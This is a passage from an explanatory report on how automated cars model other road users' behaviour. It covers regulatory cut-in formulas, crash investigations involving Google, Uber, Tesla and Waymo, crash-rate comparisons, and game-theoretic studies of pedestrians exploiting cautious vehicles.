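The formulas for d_safe and d_unsafe resemble the RSS formula. In both, the other car brakes at up to 7 m/s², and the ego vehicle responds after 0.75 seconds. The ego vehicle then brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s² for d_safe and at its maximum of 6 m/s² for d_unsafe. The model subtracts a 2-meter margin from the actual gap before comparing it with these distances. The rating is 0 above d_safe, 1 below d_unsafe, and changes linearly in between.

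The critical rating is based on whether comfortable braking is still enough to avoid a collision if the other car keeps its current speed. While this rating is 0, the simulated driver brakes at up to 4 m/s² in proportion to the proactive rating. Once the critical rating rises above 0, braking increases from 4 toward 6 m/s².

Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling at 25 m/s and a car moving at 15 m/s starts to enter its lane. The initial response depends on the gap:

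| Gap | Proactive rating | Critical rating | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 0 | 0 | None |
| 70 m | 0.53 | 0 | 2.1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 1 | 0 | 4.0 m/s² |
| 18 m | 1 | 0.48 | 5.0 m/s² |
| 15 m | 1 | 1 | 6.0 m/s² |

The braking-only driver model would not classify this cut-in as dangerous until the time to collision fell to 2 seconds, a gap of 20 meters. The fuzzy driver model starts slowing gently at about 85 meters, so it better matches what most people mean by careful driving. It also reduces the need for the sudden interventions that made Stanford's filter uncomfortable. The regulation permits guidance from either model, so a carmaker could choose the one under which more collisions are excused.

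### How often the models disagree

The choice of reference model can change whether many crashes are judged avoidable. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated road users to collide with an automated car in scenes based on recorded city traffic. They then checked whether each of three models would have avoided each crash: the fuzzy safety model, a Japanese model of the careful driver, and RSS.

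| Reference model | Crashes it would have avoided |
|---|---|
| RSS | 97.1% |
| Fuzzy safety model | 88.7% |
| Japanese careful driver | 79.7% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| None of them | 2.2% |

For the remaining 24% of crashes, whether the automated car should have avoided the collision depends on which model the examiner uses. The percentages show that "competent and careful" is not precise enough to decide hard cases, but they don't describe real traffic, because Xiao and colleagues trained the attackers to cause crashes that the fuzzy model could have avoided.

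Agreement on avoidability was even lower when the researchers used the same attackers at German roundabouts, where the fuzzy model could have avoided only 57.5% of the crashes. They attribute this to the curved approaches, which leave fewer ways to resolve a conflict by braking. A human driver might steer around the other car or wait longer before entering. A reference driver designed for highway lanes may therefore be a poor standard for city streets.

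### Laws beyond lane keeping

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses the careful driver as a standard. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The Act itself sets no braking limits or reaction times.

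The UN forum responsible for Regulation 157 has since drafted broader rules for automated driving. These rely less on fixed numerical tests and more on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. This makes sense for cities, where no list of tests could cover every encounter. It also gives manufacturers back much of the decision about what to guard against, which they have to defend to an approval authority.

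The United States is not a party to the agreement under which the UN issued Regulation 157. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The standards do not specify how hard the designers of an automated car should expect other vehicles to brake. The federal regulator can demand a recall if a vehicle proves defective, so officials may not examine a company's assumptions until those assumptions have failed on the road.

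### Whether a careful human is a high enough standard

A car that matched a careful, alert human driver in every encounter would avoid many crashes, because many involve drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This standard still seems modest beside the thousandfold improvement that Mobileye's researchers expected the public to demand.

The more serious objection is that a machine can respond faster than any person. Suppose a car cuts in 10 meters ahead of the ego vehicle, which is traveling 10 m/s faster. The cut-in test excuses a collision because the gap is below 11.8 meters. But if the ego vehicle responds in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², it needs only 7.3 meters to avoid a collision. The United Nations regulation states that automated systems may prevent some collisions that its simulated drivers cannot, and the general duty to avoid collisions would cover this case.

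The human standard therefore works reasonably well as a minimum for approving a vehicle, but less well as a defense after a crash. A manufacturer could argue that the simulated driver would also have crashed, even though its own car had the sensors and brakes to do better. However, requiring every car to brake at its physical limit could prevent some frontal collisions but cause some rear-end ones.

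The simulated drivers also enter each encounter when it is already developing. Much of a careful driver's skill is in preventing such encounters, for example by slowing down beside stationary traffic because someone might pull out. Regulation 157 requires "anticipatory behaviour" but does not specify how much. A car could pass every cut-in test and still drive in a way that exposes it to more cut-ins than a careful person would face.

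### Local driving customs

One set of numbers cannot match how people drive in dozens of countries. Weast argues that many rules of safe driving are unwritten and cultural, so a safe distance in Germany may differ from one in Italy, and developers should adjust the parameters of RSS to local expectations. Regulation 157 partly allows for such differences. Above 60 km/h, it leaves the minimum following distance to national traffic rules, but it uses the same cut-in formula everywhere.

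Under its rule for lane changes, a system that detects nobody behind must assume that a car is approaching from just beyond the range of its rear sensors. The assumed speed is 30 km/h above the limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower, so the assumption does not cover faster cars. The system may change lanes only if the approaching driver could stay at least one second's travel behind without braking harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds into the maneuver.

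For an ego vehicle at 100 km/h, this requires a clear view of about 81 meters when the assumed speed is 160 km/h. Some drivers travel at 200 km/h on stretches of German autobahn without a speed limit, and for them the same calculation gives about 167 meters. If the ego vehicle pulled out with only 81 meters of clear road, a driver approaching at 200 km/h would have to brake at about 5.5 m/s² to avoid hitting it. In a country where almost everyone stays below 130 km/h, assuming 160 km/h would delay lane changes to allow for drivers who are rarely there.

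Adjusting to local behavior is easier to justify when it makes the car expect more danger, such as faster traffic or more people crossing against the light, than when it makes the car copy a dangerous custom. If drivers in a city usually follow each other at half a second, a car that keeps two seconds will annoy them and invite others to cut in. But the car ahead can still brake just as hard, and at 50 km/h a half-second gap is only about 7 meters.

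## Crashes and needless braking on real roads

Standards and approval tests let each company decide much of which dangers its cars are designed to handle, and a bad decision may go unnoticed until the cars are in traffic. Companies seldom publish their assumptions, so the clearest evidence comes from a few crashes where investigators or the company later explained the assumptions built into the software.

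### The bus that didn't yield

On February 14, 2016, one of Google's self-driving test cars, a Lexus SUV, hit the side of a city bus in Mountain View, California. *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (Valvur, 2016) reports that it appeared to be the first crash one of these cars had caused during testing. Google accepted at least some of the responsibility.

According to Google, the car had moved to the right-hand side of a wide lane to turn right, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. It waited for several vehicles to pass and then edged back toward the middle of the lane at less than 2 mph (3 km/h). A bus was approaching from behind at about 15 mph (24 km/h). The software had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver saw the bus in the mirror and also expected it to yield. Nobody was hurt.

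Most drivers would probably have made this assumption, and it's usually right, but the maneuver's weakness was that it relied on the assumption being right. A car moving at 2 mph can stop in well under a meter, and the front of the bus had already passed the car when they touched, so the car probably still had time to stop once the bus was clearly not slowing. RSS would have required the car to stop moving toward the bus once the gap became unsafe.

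Google ran thousands of variations of the encounter in simulation and changed its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than cars. The software now allows for a wider range of behavior from large vehicles, but not from other road users. As a result, the car waits longer whenever a bus is approaching, which seems a small drawback.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

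| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and traveling along the next lane |
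| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; SUV plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; steering around it no longer possible; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
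| 0.02 | 63 km/h | n/a | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop.

Two separate faults kept the software from detecting the danger. One was in perception, where the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian and discarded the record of her earlier positions every time it changed its classification. It therefore treated her each time as a new object, with no sign that she was walking toward the SUV's lane.

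The other fault was in the behavior assumptions. The software based its predictions of a road user's path partly on a typical goal for that class of road user. It gave vehicles the goal of continuing along their lane, but gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could predict that such a person would cross only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and extrapolated from their measured movement.

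The faults made each other worse, because the classification determines which assumption applies. A planner can pass a vehicle in the next lane without slowing down because the vehicle will normally stay there, but a person in that lane may well keep walking. At 1.4 m/s, an ordinary walking pace, someone crosses a 3.5-meter lane in 2.5 seconds. If the planner had allowed for that much sideways movement by everything in the next lane, whatever its class, it would have accounted for the woman's crossing, but it would also have slowed the SUV for nearly every car it passed.

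The safety models described earlier still apply to this case, even though crossing there violated Arizona law. The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was already in the road. Both RSS and Munich's legal safety would have required braking if the software had recognized her. The SUV was 74 meters away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and braking at about 2.7 m/s², as in an ordinary stop for a traffic light, would have stopped it in time.

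Uber also had good reason to expect such crossings. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported that they occasionally encountered people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company trained its operators to handle jaywalkers but did not design its software to predict jaywalking.

### The one-second delay

When the software finally recognized the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it deliberately did not brake. Uber's design defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or building up the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software followed these steps:

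1. It suppressed braking for one second. During that time it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. No alert sounded.
2. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, it then braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If not, it sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the vehicle brake or swerve violently when there was no danger. Waiting a second does filter out many false alarms, since a misread reflection will often have vanished by then. But the delay did not improve the predictions, and it applied equally to real threats.

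Because of the third step, the SUV would brake hard if it could prevent a collision but hardly at all if it could only make the collision less severe. The NTSB concluded that this increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The SUV was about 22 meters away 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation suggests that if it had started braking then, without the delay but with the same limit on how fast the braking could build up, it would have hit the woman at about 50 km/h instead of 63. If the limit had also been raised to the 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 35 km/h. Removing the delay alone would have achieved fairly little, because the software would still have applied the brakes too gently at first.

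The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software recognized the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the others. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse. Still, a fairly simple system did well because it braked hard as soon as it detected a threat.

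After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to consider that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk and to keep each object's history when its classification changed. Uber shortened the delay before braking in stages and then removed it, and it let the software brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

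Uber reported no increase in false alarms from these changes. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Those tests provide little evidence that Uber had solved the original problem, which was to avoid needless emergency stops at 45 mph (72 km/h).

### Braking for nothing

The largest official record of needless braking concerns driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise. In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating "phantom braking" in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. It then had 354 complaints from a fleet of an estimated 416,000 cars and knew of no crashes, according to the opening summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022).

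The closing summary, also titled *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 separate reports. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints itself, and Tesla received most of the rest. Typically, a car on a highway slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many reports mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator.

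NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026 without requiring any action, citing the low demonstrated hazard. It said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. Complaints had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, but the number of complaints also rose and fell with press coverage.

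Normal following distances can help explain the absence of crashes. Suppose a Tesla slows by 15 mph (6.7 m/s) and the driver behind starts braking just as hard 1.5 seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by about 10 meters, which matters only if that driver was following very closely. This supports Weast's view that needless braking is a matter of comfort, provided others keep their distance. But a driver in these cars could cancel the braking within a second or two, and a driverless car has nobody to do that.

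Phantom braking can result from a perception error, so it is not evidence of a large adversary set. A car that mistakes a shadow for a stopped truck will brake even if it assumes that everyone else drives perfectly. Stanford's X1, by contrast, knew a neighboring vehicle's exact position and swerved away because of what that vehicle might do next. To tell the two causes apart, one can check whether the car perceived the road correctly when it braked. The remedy is better sensing if it did not, and a different assumption about behavior if it did.

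The Tesla complaints mostly look like perception errors. NHTSA noted that some of the pattern coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. Some of the cars may have been reacting to vehicles in neighboring lanes, which would involve behavior assumptions, but drivers' complaints aren't enough to determine whether they were.

In practice, designers can also use the same remedy for both kinds of error. If a car brakes too often, they can require more evidence before it brakes, as Uber did. This reduces needless braking from either cause, but it delays the response to every real threat.

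### Cars hit from behind

If automated cars brake needlessly, other drivers should hit them from behind more often. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind in 25 of these, and the test vehicle struck something in only two. These counts seem consistent with needless braking, but they don't establish it, because a car that never hits anybody will also be in crashes caused mostly by other people's mistakes.

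In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared rear-end crashes in federal reports on automated vehicles with those in a national sample of crashes involving human drivers, counting only crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Human-driven cars hit and are hit equally often, because each rear-end crash between them has one striking car and one struck car. For every 100 times another vehicle hit a driverless car from behind, a driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times (95% confidence interval: 5 to 23).

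The ratio would be low if driverless cars rarely hit others, but also if they braked abruptly and were often hit as a result. Jang looked for signs of abrupt braking and found none. In rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. This doesn't seem to rule out abrupt braking, since a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

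Crash rates per mile help distinguish between the explanations. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, publishes its crash data by type. Through June 2026, its cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, 48% fewer than the estimated total of about 169 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The reduction was larger for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, at 96%.

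Applying Jang's ratio to Waymo's 88 crashes gives about 10 in which the Waymo hit the car ahead and 78 in which the car behind hit the Waymo. Human drivers would have had about 85 of each. The estimate is rough, because the two sources cover different years and define crashes differently. But it suggests that Waymo's cars rarely run into the car ahead, and that others run into them about as often as into any other car. Waymo's cars therefore don't seem to cause many extra rear-end crashes by braking needlessly, or to avoid many by braking smoothly.

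One of the rare exceptions resulted from a reasonable-behavior assumption. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with a trained operator on board and includes simulations of what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. The automated car ran into the vehicle ahead only once, in simulation, after a driver cut in and immediately braked. Waymo called the driver's maneuver "consistent with antagonistic motive". The UN's cut-in test excludes this maneuver.

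### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo's cars once had a reputation for being too polite. In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He considered this necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy traffic, because overly passive cars disrupt it.

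One pedestrian told the newspaper that he walked across in front of a Waymo and it started accelerating as soon as he was past its front end. Waiting until he reached the sidewalk would have guarded against him turning around. Like most human drivers, the car relied on him to keep walking.

Other behavior is harder to defend as ordinary confidence. WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with the newspaper's reporter, mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. An illegal U-turn concerns the rules the car applies to its own driving much more than what it expects of others, and a company can relax those rules without changing the adversary set.

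Waymo has also had a series of recalls, which for these cars usually means a software update:

| Date | Problem | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| June 2026 | Driving past ramp closures into construction sites | Nearly 4,000 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes; failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (two recalls) | 4,488 |

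The vehicle counts come from *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026), *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026), and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

The school-bus case is the most relevant to assumptions about others. Drivers have to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing because a child they can't see may run out from in front of it. In effect, the law requires every driver to include that hidden child in the adversary set, whether or not the driver thinks a child is likely. The December recall apparently didn't solve the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo's recall filing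 reported no collisions.

The November recalls came days after California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's motor-vehicle department cited three cars that drove into restricted construction zones and one that tried to get past a Highway Patrol car deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

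Neither the recalls nor the state's reasons establish a link between these incidents and the more assertive driving style, though trying to pass a patrol car is consistent with one. The school-bus and closure problems look more like failures to understand a scene than the result of assumptions about how other people would behave. Even a car that drives cautiously can enter a closed lane if it fails to recognize the cones.

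### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's comparison covers the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven on surface streets without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% intervals assume that the crash counts follow a Poisson distribution and that the human rate is exact.

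| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The main uncertainty is in the figures for human drivers. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are thought to go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

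An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found a similar pattern in older data, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. This figure rests on 64 crashes, so the same Poisson calculation gives an interval of about 60% to 76%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

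Waymo combines all its software versions in one crash total, so the effect of the more assertive style can't be measured directly. Its page also mentions an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a distance the company had reached by about March 2025. Subtracting this from the current total leaves 46 crashes in the next 200 million miles, so the rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, far more than chance would explain. Much else changed over the same period, including the mix of cities and the software's other abilities. If assertive driving did make serious crashes more likely, these other changes more than offset the increase.

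### Assumptions hidden behind a low crash rate

These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate. They are much weaker evidence that the software guards against the right behavior by other road users, because better sensing, faster reactions, keeping to the speed limit, or the absence of drunk driving could also explain a low crash rate.

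Suppose two companies have identical cars, except that only one company's cars guard against a sudden swerve from the next lane. If such swerves would cause one injury crash every 50 million miles in the unguarded cars, the other company would have five or six more crashes over 271 million miles. Chance can move a total of 182 crashes by about 26 in either direction, so nobody could detect the difference from the totals.

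The rarest behavior is the hardest to assess. If a certain kind of driving has caused no crash in 271 million miles, its true crash rate could still be as high as one every 90 million miles, at 95% confidence. At that rate, autonomous cars driving the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2022 would have about 35,000 of these crashes a year. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

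Crash rates also miss most of the problems caused by excessive caution. They would not include the 25,900 reports of phantom braking in Teslas, because NHTSA found no collision among them, or a robotaxi that freezes at a junction for five minutes, unless another road user hits it.

To match police records, Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo vehicle. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason, the car behind it stops in time, and a third car hits the second, the comparison leaves that crash out. It also leaves out such crashes when a human driver causes them, so it isn't biased in Waymo's favor by design. But RSS doesn't account for this kind of crash either.

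Finding out what a car guards against requires other evidence, such as when its safety software overrode the planner, how hard the car braked, and what nearby road users did next. Pek and Althoff published some figures of this kind for their BMW. US rules require companies to report crashes, but not this data or even the number of miles driven.

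## Pedestrians and drivers who exploit a cautious car

The safety models described so far take other people's behavior as given, but people watch the car and adjust to it. If they learn that it always gives way, some may start taking priority they would never take from a human driver, and limits based on recordings of ordinary traffic will then be out of date.

### The crossing game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyzes this problem using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a driver play a milder version at a crosswalk without a signal, where each wants to go first but neither wants a collision.

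The table gives illustrative losses in seconds, first for the pedestrian and then for the driver. A collision counts as a loss of a million seconds for the pedestrian and 100,000 for the driver.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0 / 5 | 1,000,000 / 100,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | 10 / 5 | 10 / 0 |

In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. If both are attentive, there are two equilibria without random choices: the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going.

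Human inattention rules out the outcome in which the pedestrian crosses and the driver yields. Suppose one driver in 1,000 is drunk or distracted and will not stop. The pedestrian's average loss from crossing is then 1,000 seconds, even if every attentive driver yields, compared with only 10 seconds from waiting. The pedestrian therefore waits and the driver keeps going. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) gives this as the reason pedestrians on most streets yield even when they have the right of way.

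If the car always yields, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies. The pedestrian then loses nothing by crossing and still loses 10 seconds by waiting, so the only equilibrium is for the pedestrian to cross. With these payoffs, crossing remains the better choice as long as the car fails to stop less than once in 100,000 times. The pedestrian still needs to leave the car enough distance to stop. At 50 km/h, a car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 16 meters.

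Millard-Ball expects automated cars' caution to make them slow in dense city centers, with cyclists riding in front of them and other automated cars cutting in. Cities could put up fences and punish jaywalking, or give pedestrians more street space. Whether taking advantage of that caution counts as exploitation depends partly on who has priority. At a marked crosswalk, a pedestrian who no longer fears the car may only be using a right that human drivers often ignore.

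However, current robotaxis do not always yield. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes a test by the Washington Post's Geoffrey Fowler, who recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop at a marked crosswalk in one week. Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Pedestrians who have seen a Waymo fail to stop have good reason to let the next one pass before crossing.

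### How much a car loses by always yielding

Camara and Fox argue in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022) that a car that always yields will make no progress in busy areas if every pedestrian takes advantage of it. A standard formula for waiting times gives an estimate of how busy the area has to be. If pedestrians arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and the car needs a gap of g seconds between them, its average wait in seconds is (e^(λg) − 1)/λ − g. The table uses a gap of 5 seconds.

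| Pedestrians arrive on average every | Car's average wait |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 1 second | 142 seconds |

A car that always yields is therefore delayed slightly on a quiet street but barely moves outside a busy station. The calculation assumes that nobody makes room for the car, although many people would, as the diners in the Caltech cafeteria did for the robot.

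Drivers who cut in delay the car less than pedestrians do, because traffic keeps moving. In the earlier RSS example, a car at 50 km/h kept a gap of 34 meters. If another vehicle enters that gap, the car has to drop back by about 39 meters, including the other vehicle's length, which delays it by 2.8 seconds at that speed. Twenty cut-ins would delay it by less than a minute. Exploitation mainly threatens progress where the car has to cross or join a stream of people who never leave a gap.

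### Whether the car has to be dangerous

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) uses a model called Sequential Chicken to study how a car can avoid getting stuck. The car and a pedestrian approach the same point along rows of squares, and on every turn each chooses to advance one square or two. Slowing down loses time, but arriving together is far worse for both.

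A computer solves the game backward from the collision. In the last position where the car and the pedestrian can still avoid a crash, they avoid it only if exactly one of them slows down, so each slows with a probability of about one half. Farther away, each is less likely to slow on any given turn. There is always a small chance that neither gives way in time. If the car removed that chance by always slowing, the pedestrian would have no reason to slow.

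This result doesn't imply that a real car must sometimes hit people. The model leaves out complete stops, so two players who both keep slowing down still collide, whereas a real car can stop a meter short. Fox and his co-authors also limit their result to cars that signal only through their position, and they suggest that other signals could reduce the risk.

The pedestrian's choice depends on the expected loss from crossing, and injury is only one possible loss. In the table above, crossing saves 10 seconds, so any expected loss worth more than that is enough to deter it. A one-in-100,000 risk of a collision would be about enough, but if people still contested a million crossings a year, the cars would hit about ten of them. A certain delay of more than 10 seconds would deter pedestrians just as well, and so would a fine. If people value their time at $18 an hour, 10 seconds are worth 5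 cents, so a $100 fine would be enough if more than one offender in 2,000 had to pay it.

Camara and Fox accept that a smaller penalty could replace the threat of a collision. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models cyclists meeting automated cars and changes the payoffs so that the cyclists yield in equilibrium.

### Testing delay as a punishment

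In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested a penalty that involved no danger. They recruited people online to play a game in which the player and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. Each person played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

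For 18 players, the automated car always backed off if the human took the bridge out of turn. For the other 37, it also backed off, but it honked and then punished the player in the next round. It drove onto the bridge first and blocked the way for 18 seconds. The researchers calculated this response as a Stackelberg punishment, the strategy that solves

maximize V_A(π_A, M(π_A)) subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ

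Here π_A is the car's strategy, M(π_A) is the player's best reply to it, and V_A and V_B are the rewards of the car and the player. The car maximizes its own reward while keeping the player's at or below θ, set at 2 cents, so that the player gains little by bullying it.

About 15% of the players never took the bridge out of turn. Of those who did, all 16 in the group without punishment did it again. In the punished group, 14 of 31 stopped after the first time, and most of the others stopped within a few more rounds. One player wrote that a single slow round was enough to show that bullying wasn't worth it.

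The experiment shows that mere delay can deter people, but the players had an unusual reason to care because they immediately met the same car again. A robotaxi that punished the next person it met would usually punish a stranger, along with everyone waiting behind. To make the method work on a street, a company would have to recognize individuals across its fleet, which would raise privacy problems. Cooper and colleagues also did not separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay.

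### A real vehicle that sometimes refuses to yield

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real automated vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed 20 times in front of a small car carrying a human safety operator. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the participants had to take small steps, which slowed them to about 2/7 of their normal walking speed. When the car and a pedestrian were on course to meet, the car randomly kept its speed or halved it, with probabilities from the model.

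The participants usually gave way well before they reached the car. Their cumulative probability of yielding rose from about zero at 4 meters to almost one near the meeting point, much as the model predicts. They went first in 57% of the contested situations, but this figure is weak evidence of who would go first on a street, because the operator moved the car's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close.

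The participants seemed to have little fear of a collision. The model fitted their behavior best when it treated a collision as being as bad as losing 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect the figure to be millions of seconds in real traffic. People may have been avoiding the discomfort of having a vehicle come too close. If so, a car could make people yield by entering their personal space without touching them. But the participants knew that the operator would stop the car, and at that speed it could hardly have hurt them. The experiment didn't include a car that always yielded, so it can't show how much difference the car's refusals to yield made.

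Three emergency stops during the trials support Millard-Ball's prediction more directly. In each case, the participant admitted to deliberately testing the operator and said they would have been less aggressive without that protection.

### What people do around automated cars in traffic

Studies of public roads have found less exploitation than these games suggest. *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent field experiment, which collected its data on Maryland freeways in 2019. The researchers drove a Cadillac with a driver-assistance system. The car was sometimes unmarked and sometimes had "self-driving" signs and a lit panel that read "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF".

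Drivers stared at the labeled car longer and took more time to pass it, but they did not cut in front of it or tailgate it significantly more often than the unmarked car. They tailgated it less when the panel read "ON" than when it read "OFF". This is good evidence that a label alone does not provoke bullying on a freeway. It is weaker evidence about city streets, because freeway drivers had little to gain by cutting in and few could have known from experience how such a car would respond.

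*It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 52 people who regularly met driverless cars in US cities. The most common responses included being more cautious around the cars, letting them pass, and waving or gawking at them. Some people took advantage of the cars by cutting them off, slowing them down or crossing recklessly in front of them. The study probably understates this behavior, because people may not admit to it in an interview. In *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a field study with a hidden driver, many pedestrians reported relying on the vehicle's own cues when deciding to cross.

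Road users may become less cautious around automated vehicles as they gain experience with them. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV reports in *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?* that cyclists who had dealt with a self-driving shuttle liked it more but were less inclined to give it the right of way. Camara and Fox also cite a video analysis as evidence that pedestrians may take advantage of an automated vehicle once they understand how it behaves. The analysis, *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and Fox, 2019), covered 22 hours of footage of automated vehicles in La Rochelle and Trikala.

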